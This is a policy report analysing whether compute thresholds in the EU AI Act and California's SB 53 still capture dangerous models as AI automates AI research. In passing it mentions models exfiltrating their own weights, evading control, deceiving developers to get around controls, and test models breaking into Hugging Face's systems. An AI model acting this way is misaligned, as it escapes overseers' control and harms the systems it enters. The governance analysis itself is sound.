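# Do Training-Compute Triggers in Frontier AI Laws Still Work When AI Does AI Research?

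## How a compute trigger works and why lawmakers chose it

A training-compute threshold determines which artificial intelligence (AI) models a law covers, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers train large models on vast amounts of data using thousands of specialised chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations those chips perform. When the total passes the threshold, the developer takes on legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and New York's RAISE Act also uses a compute threshold.

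Suppose a company trains a model with about 5 × 10^25 operations, and a year later trains a successor with the same amount. In the meantime its researchers, or its older AI models, have found a better training method, and the successor can break into computer networks that its predecessor could not. This new ability doesn't trigger any new duties under the EU or California compute thresholds, because they count only the operations used in training. The company owes the same duties for each model in the EU, where both are above the threshold, and neither model reaches California's higher one.

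### Counting operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The triggers are based on the total number of operations used over the whole of training. That total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

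Developers can also estimate the total before they switch on a single chip, with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. The six comes from the work that each parameter causes for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four operations more. (Some models send each token through only part of the network. For those, the formula uses only the parameters that take part.)

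Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) takes six times the product of those numbers, or 4.8 × 10^25 operations, which is the figure for the company in the example above. About 25,000 A100 chips running at full speed would need ten weeks to do this. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run near their rated peak.

The European Commission lets a developer either track its chip usage or calculate compute from the model's architecture, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces one of the Commission's worked examples, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The rule of thumb gives the same figure.

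Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measuring compute mattered little, since the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year and would soon pass any threshold by a wide margin. The method matters more for a developer whose runs have stopped growing and are just below a threshold.

### Where the operations go

AI models use compute at several stages, and the laws treat these stages differently. Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Post-training covers all later training of the same model, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Inference is the use of the finished model. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a user can use far more than usual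 on a hard problem by letting the model reason at length or by running many copies at once.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They noted that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that developers re-tune their models so often that constantly re-measuring compute would be a heavy burden. Lawmakers did not follow this recommendation. A recital of the AI Act counts all compute meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and SB 53 also counts later training. Neither law counts the inference that customers pay for after release.

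Developers can get more capability from the same amount of training compute by improving their methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, run and interpret the experiments that produce these improvements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research and development AI does, and gives a first snapshot from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

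### Four kinds of trigger

Compute is only one of the facts that can trigger a legal duty. A release trigger applies when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. A size trigger depends on how large the company is, usually measured by revenue. An incident trigger applies after something goes wrong, for instance when a model causes serious harm or escapes its developer's control.

SB 53 uses all four. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists safety frameworks that large developers must publish, transparency reports on their models, and reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But these duties apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If the company in the example has never crossed that threshold, it would not have to report an incident to California even if its new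 model broke into somebody's network.

The triggers also differ in how early they can operate, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call "determination time" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A developer can estimate training compute while still budgeting, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and it learns the effect on the public even later. A duty to secure a model against theft during training therefore cannot depend on tests run after training ends.

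### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler based much of their argument on timing. Companies carefully plan training runs that cost millions of dollars, so they know in advance roughly how many operations a run will use, and a regulator can require precautions for the run itself.

They also held that the compute figure is hard to manipulate. With a given architecture and training algorithm, fewer operations produce a weaker model, so a developer that stays below the threshold to avoid the law gives up capability. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate because a company could hold down its result on one test without harming the product. Outsiders can also check the compute figure, since the cloud companies that rent out chips can see how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Outside checks matter because self-declared coverage has a poor record. Bommasani and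 colleagues point to earlier AI policy in New York, where regulated companies decided for themselves whether the rules applied and widespread "null compliance" followed.

The most contested part of the case for compute triggers is the claim that training compute indicates how dangerous a model is. This claim rests on scaling laws, which are measured patterns linking more training compute to lower loss, the error in a model's predictions. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that each link is loose. Capabilities sometimes jump while loss falls smoothly, and the risk from a given capability depends heavily on who wants to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves.

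Compute thresholds also appealed to lawmakers because only expensive training runs cross them, which probably did the most to make them politically acceptable. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold that high excludes universities and most start-ups, so the law needs no special exemption for them.

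They concluded that compute should serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination, and that the results of that examination should determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compared this with American environmental practice, in which a contaminant above a set concentration triggers a fuller risk assessment but does not by itself prove harm. The cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. Falling below the threshold therefore means only that a model was not selected for closer examination, not that it passed a safety test. That is tolerable as long as few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

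### From the 2023 order to SB 53

The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to report how they protected those models from theft, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The drafters were targeting future models. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a general-purpose model above 10^26. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

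California tried next with SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill combined the 10^26 figure with a training cost of more than $100 million. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that if one company fine-tuned another's covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, the result would have counted as a new covered model. With less, it would have counted as a derivative of the original. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

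Newsom then commissioned an expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. It advised against using training compute alone and added two newer worries to the familiar ones. Developers were shifting compute from training to inference, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) made compute harder to account for. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) still kept the 10^26 threshold, but it includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

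### The assumption underneath

A compute trigger works only if a large gain in capability requires a large training run. Heim and Koessler knew this could stop being true, but they expected any change to be gradual, giving regulators time to adjust the threshold. The link between capability gains and large training runs can fail in several ways, not all of which need the same fix.

Better algorithms weaken a compute trigger most directly. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability has been falling 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the low end and under seven months at the high end, which is faster than most legislatures can amend a law. If automated AI research works, it would speed up this decline, because AI systems would find the improvements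 as well as benefit from them. Heim and Koessler's argument against gaming does not apply here because it assumes a fixed algorithm.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because chips get cheaper and budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. This growth is a reason to raise the threshold. A regulator that instead lowers it to keep up with more efficient algorithms may end up supervising hundreds of models, most of them unremarkable by then.

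Post-training also weakens the assumption. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that enhancements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, at a small fraction of the cost. They suggested that regulators leave a safety margin of about tenfold, but doubted that such methods would let a model overtake whole generations of larger ones. The scaling laws give little guidance on that point because they predict pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

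Inference compute is even harder to fit into a rule about training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) roughly estimates that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. Ord concedes that many techniques plateau well before that, though developers keep raising the plateau. Existing thresholds classify each model as potentially dangerous or not. If the legal count included inference, the same model would be covered by the law for one customer but not for another, depending on how much each spent on inference.

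Distillation lets a developer acquire part of a stronger model's ability without repeating the training that produced it. Whether the stronger model's operations count toward the new model's total depends on the accounting rules. Internal use raises a timing problem, because a company can use a model for its own research for months before releasing it, and duties that begin at release do not apply during that time.

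## The EU AI Act: a presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act allows exceptions to its threshold of 10^25 training operations. A developer whose model crosses it can argue that the model does not belong among general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's most heavily regulated class. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add models trained with fewer operations to that class.

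The Act does not say exactly what counts as training or when an altered model becomes a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provides most of the answers. It came out two weeks before the rules for these models began to apply in August 2025. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

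### Two thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition has no numerical threshold, so the Commission added an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes that much compute.

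The Commission had first proposed 10^22 operations, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts. It raised the figure after deciding that its smallest reference models, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, did not represent what the Act should cover. The test has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech is too narrow to qualify as general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can still qualify.

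Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, called providers in the Act, must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models that pose systemic risk, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the additional duties of notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, and reporting incidents. The provider must also evaluate the model and protect it against theft and attack.

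Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The Commission does not tie the phrase to a fixed level of ability, so the required level rises as the best models improve.

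This moving definition affects how much algorithmic progress undermines the Act. Suppose a better training method lets a company reproduce last year's best model with 5 × 10^24 operations. The copy is below the compute threshold, and it may also lack high-impact capabilities, because the best models have improved since. That result is sensible if the regulator is concerned with the newest and least understood abilities, but poor if the concern is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which remains dangerous even when newer models are better at it.

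### Notifying the Commission

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts, so a company planning a run of 4.8 × 10^25 operations has to give notice before it has a model.

A company planning to train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations doesn't have to notify, but it must keep counting operations throughout the model's life. If it later decides to add 3 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, the total will reach 1.1 × 10^25. The two-week notification period starts when the company knows this, which may be before the extra training begins.

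The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. Operations count equally whatever number format the chips use, so a developer cannot lower its total by training with less precise arithmetic. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so a developer that in good faith reports 9 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still have met the standard.

Article 52 appears to require notice for any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute went into it. The European Commission interprets this duty more narrowly. Under its guidelines, until it adopts further rules, a developer must give notice only if its model's training compute reaches 10^25 operations or if it becomes a provider by heavily modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer that matches the best models with 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore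 have built a systemic-risk model, as Article 51 defines it, without having to give notice.

### What counts toward the total

As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what counts and what doesn't.

| Use of compute | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
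| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans" | No |
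| Training the stronger model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers | No |

Whether compute used for discarded work counts depends on why the developer discarded it. If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the full set to find the best ones. If an experiment in generating data fails and the developer throws away the results, none of its compute counts.

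The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, although it has become a major part of training. The compute for adjusting the model's parameters clearly counts. The compute for generating the model's many attempts at each task should also count under the general rule, because the model learns from them much as it does from synthetic data. The compute for training a separate reward model does not count, but the Commission does not address the compute for running it, so developers could report different totals for identical training.

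The rules treat distillation much more leniently. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 4.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Suppose another company pays to have it write a trillion tokens of private training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds about 8 × 10^23 operations. The company then trains a 50-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including the new ones, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations. It reports a total of 3.8 × 10^24, well under the threshold, although its model has learned from one that took more than ten times as much compute.

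The exclusion for research fits an older way of working, in which people run experiments, read the results and choose a better training method. If an AI system designs the experiments, interprets them and writes the new training code, the lessons are no longer "learnt by humans". Read literally, the exclusion would not cover those experiments, and their compute would count towards the total under the general rule. The Commission probably did not intend this. Counting that compute would also be hard, because one discovery can improve every model a company trains afterwards, and the guidelines give no way to divide the compute among them. The amount of compute used to make a discovery may also have little to do with how much it improved the model.

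### When a changed model is still the same model

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run. Everything the provider later builds on that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. If a company gives a covered model another round of reinforcement learning and sells the result under a new name, the upgrade is still covered. The company doesn't need to notify the Commission again, but it must continue to assess and reduce the model's risks. A successor with its own pretraining run is a new model, and its training compute is counted separately.

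This rule deals well with one weakness of compute triggers. A large gain from post-training that uses little compute cannot take a covered model out of the Act, and the extra operations count toward the total for a model just below the threshold. The rule also has the odd temporary effect of giving a company that keeps improving an old base model longer to comply than one that pretrains a new model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and the Commission applies that deadline to such a model's whole lifecycle.

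The treatment of in-house distillation is less clear. The Commission lists it among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and says it therefore interprets "model" broadly. A small model that a company derives from its own large one might count as part of the large model's lifecycle, and so be covered. If the small model has its own pretraining run, it looks more like a new model, whose compute total excludes the large model's training.

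The Commission treats an outsider who modifies the model as a new provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

For the model trained with 4.8 × 10^25 operations, a third of the original compute is 1.6 × 10^25. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a modifier would have to train all 400 billion parameters on about 6.7 trillion more tokens to reach it. Ordinary fine-tuning, at around 1% of pretraining compute, would use about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. If the modifier uses more than a third of the original compute, the new model is presumed to pose systemic risk, like the original, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

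Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. If they can't estimate it, their limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model in the example would therefore exceed this fallback limit if it couldn't estimate the original compute, but would be far below the usual limit if it could.

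The Commission made the test relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it wanted to treat small and large models alike. But the test can leave a model without a responsible provider. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and an outsider adds 2 × 10^24. The combined total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the outsider used less than a third of the original compute and so does not become a provider under the test. The original developer didn't do the extra training, so neither company has to notify the Commission.

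The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the test as forward-looking. But post-training can produce gains far out of proportion to the compute it uses, so the test will miss many modifications that matter for safety. The Commission could still rely on its underlying standard, a significant change in capability, but modifiers have no equally simple way to tell whether they have met it.

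### Rebutting the presumption

When a provider notifies the Commission that a model has crossed 10^25 operations, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider can support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training has not finished. The Commission also wants information on the model's architecture, data and expected tool use. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

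The Commission treats a model capable of serious harm as posing systemic risk even if the provider has installed filters to prevent that harm. The filters become part of how the provider meets its duties. Submitting arguments against the classification doesn't suspend those duties, which end only when the Commission accepts the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

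This procedure should become more useful as more models pass 10^25 operations, because more of them will be well behind the best and their providers will have good grounds for release from the extra duties. But the Commission will have to examine each case, using the same specialists it needs to find dangerous models below the threshold.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training took far fewer than 10^25 operations. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. These are the model's number of parameters, the size or quality of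 its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

These criteria can account for capability from almost any source. Improvements from a better algorithm, reinforcement learning or distillation would show up in the benchmark results, and a model that performs well because it works with many tools or with little supervision could qualify for that reason. The Commission can also amend the criteria.

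Designation takes effect later than the compute presumption. A model that crosses 10^25 operations is covered from that moment, even if its provider fails to notify the Commission, which can fine the provider for the omission. A model that the Commission designates under Annex XIII is covered only once the provider learns of the decision. A designation that may come a year after training therefore doesn't require anyone to take precautions during training. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation, but the request must give new reasons.

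The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole law. Article 51 requires this when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. A review of three to six months is slow compared with the fastest estimates of algorithmic progress.

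The provision doesn't specify whether the threshold should be lowered to account for better algorithms or raised to exclude unremarkable models. Under the same article, the Commission can also supplement the compute figure with benchmarks or other indicators.

There is no public sign that the Commission had used any of these powers by early December 2026. Its consolidated text of the Act, dated 27 July 2026 and including that year's amendments, still set the threshold at 10^25. No designation is publicly known, and no published copy has been found of the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. The Commission could have designated a model without announcing it, because it may withhold business secrets from the list, but it would have to publish any change to the threshold in the EU's Official Journal.

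The European Commission (2025) has published six preparatory reports by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models and decide when they might pose systemic risk. One deals specifically with training-compute thresholds.

### Duties that last, and the Code of Practice

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life. The European Commission expects providers to do this continuously, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. The provider must also keep its documentation current, secure the model and the computers it runs on, and report serious incidents. These include cyberattacks on the model and cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control, according to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules.

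The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into specific commitments. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information.

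Under the safety chapter, signatories run lighter evaluations at set points during a model's life. They can choose those points by elapsed time, development stage or training compute, or by inference compute, which the Act's threshold does not count. They must update their report to the AI Office when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because of further post-training, new tools or more inference compute. They generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market.

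The code also requires signatories to consider a model's ability to automate AI research and development as a possible source of systemic risk, and its account of loss of control includes AI that creates or improves other AI systems on its own. The code therefore addresses several ways a covered model's capability can rise without a larger training run, but it doesn't extend coverage to any new models. If a company's AI systems discover a much better training method, the company need not apply the safety chapter to a resulting model that falls below 10^25 operations, unless the Commission designates that model.

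Signing the code has limited legal value. Only formal European standards create a presumption that a company complies with the Act, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note on the law's implementation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

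The AI Office still prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers when those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their risk duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies.

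The office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget.

### How the Commission would find out

The Act deals with capable models below 10^25 operations mainly through the Commission's power to designate them. Although good on paper, this power requires the Commission to learn that a model exists and show that it is capable enough, whereas above the threshold the developer must notify the Commission.

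For a released model, this may not take long. Outside researchers test new models within days, and a model that matched the best ones with a fraction of their compute would attract attention quickly. The AI Office can request technical documentation from providers below the threshold, although the Act exempts providers of many free and open-source models from that duty. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. But designation would still come after release, when customers would already be using the model or, if its weights were public, anyone could have downloaded it.

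Before release, the Commission depends much more on the company or its employees. In July 2026, for example, two OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. The Act generally exempts testing before release, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, so it was unclear what the Commission could do even once it knew.

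Uuk reports that in November the AI Office presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of recent technical developments, including the automation of AI research. The Commission could also shift more of the reporting to developers without a new statute. If it adopted a delegated act adding suitable benchmarks to Article 51, a company whose model reached the required scores would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training had taken only 10^24 operations.

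## California's SB 53: 10^26 operations, with later training counted

Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 gives no official the power to apply the law to a dangerous model that falls below its compute threshold. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires less of developers. The largest must publish and follow their own rules for managing catastrophic risk and report certain incidents to the state, but the law sets no safety standard of its own.

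The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of the final bill, justified the choice of compute by reasoning that progress in AI came mostly from scaling, so the leading models at any time would generally be those trained with the most compute. Its examples included R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A month later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

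### Three definitions

SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses this term to define one class of model and two classes of developer.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so, as in the EU, switching number formats doesn't lower the total. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

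A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Most companies that adapt other people's models fall outside these definitions, because a single developer has to supply all the compute needed to reach the threshold. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 10^24 of its own. The result is still a frontier model, but the company doesn't become a frontier developer, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's one-third test that could make it one. As in the EU, two companies can also jointly take a model past the threshold without either owing any duties, for example if one uses 9 × 10^25 operations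 and the other 2 × 10^25.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just under 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to avoid the $500 million revenue threshold. Setting up subsidiaries wouldn't get a company under the revenue threshold, because the law adds together the revenue of all companies under common control, but it has no such rule for compute. If a parent company did the pretraining and its subsidiary did the reinforcement learning, each could argue that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A court might well reject that argument, because the act directs judges to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes.

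### What triggers each duty

| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger | Covers models below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" | Large frontier developers | Becoming a large frontier developer | Not required |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | No |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | No |
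| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Discovering an incident | Encouraged only |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Making a statement | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Becoming a frontier developer | Yes |

In the framework, the developer must explain how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it takes as a result, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a frontier model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers must review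 the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a frontier model available to outsiders. Giving someone access mainly to develop or test the model doesn't count. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer has some control over when later versions need a new report, because it sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to require one.

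SB 53 also applies to models that a company uses only internally. Large frontier developers must review their risk assessments before deciding to use a frontier model extensively inside the company, and must send confidential summaries of any such assessments to the Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly committee notes that an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

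Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is injured or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a frontier model broke into a company's network and copied its files without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, that would probably not count.

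The whistleblower rules cover more models than the rest of the law because they refer to foundation models instead of frontier models. A frontier developer therefore may not retaliate against an employee who warns the Attorney General about a smaller model that poses a catastrophic risk. But the rules protect only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. The Assembly committee records that one change removed contractors.

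An engineer outside the safety team could still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations. That law may not help if the danger comes from a model below the threshold, because the company may not have broken any law.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. They are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under SB 53.

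### A stronger model below the threshold

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025. The next year it finds a better training method and pretrains a new model from scratch with 6 × 10^25 operations. The new model is much better than the first at breaking into computer networks.

The company is still a large frontier developer. The definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no date after which the old model stops counting. The company must keep its framework in place and follow it for the 2025 model. The stronger model isn't a frontier model, so the company can release it without a transparency report and leave it out of the summaries it sends to the state. If the company loses control of the stronger model and someone is hurt, the law encourages a report but doesn't require one. The company's safety staff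 keep their right to warn the Attorney General.

The company could write a framework that covers all its models. SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so the Attorney General might try to enforce that wider promise. The company would have a good defence, because the law defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks and counts only risks from frontier models as catastrophic.

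The law does apply to part of the research behind the new model if the 2025 model helped with it. Having a frontier model design and run experiments is internal use, so the company's framework must address the catastrophic risks of that work, including the risk that the 2025 model gets around human oversight. The framework doesn't have to cover what the new model might do once it exists. This is the closest SB 53 comes to regulating automated AI research, and it applies only if the AI system doing the research is above the threshold.

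If the company had instead improved its 2025 model with more reinforcement learning, the result would still have been a frontier model, with all the duties that follow. Two equally dangerous models can therefore face different rules because one developer started from scratch. A competitor that reached the same abilities without crossing 10^26 would have no duties under SB 53, however large its revenue, and its staff would not have the law's whistleblower protections.

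Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws like SB 53 should cover large AI developers rather than particular models. SB 53 only partly does this. One large training run permanently makes a company a frontier developer, but most of the company's duties still depend on how much compute went into each model.

### Counting several rounds of reinforcement learning

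The counting rule works better when a developer keeps training the same model. Suppose a company that has never crossed the threshold pretrains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then trains it further in three rounds of reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Operations added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| First round | 1 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Second round | 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
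| Third round | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 |

The version produced by the third round is a frontier model. The company becomes a frontier developer slightly earlier, when it begins that round intending to pass 10^26 operations. If its revenue is high enough, it needs a framework from then on, because the law gives no grace period. The transparency report isn't due until the company releases the model.

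Customers may still be using the versions from the first two rounds. These appear to stay outside the law, although SB 53 doesn't specify whether successive versions are one model or several. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they would all count as the same model.

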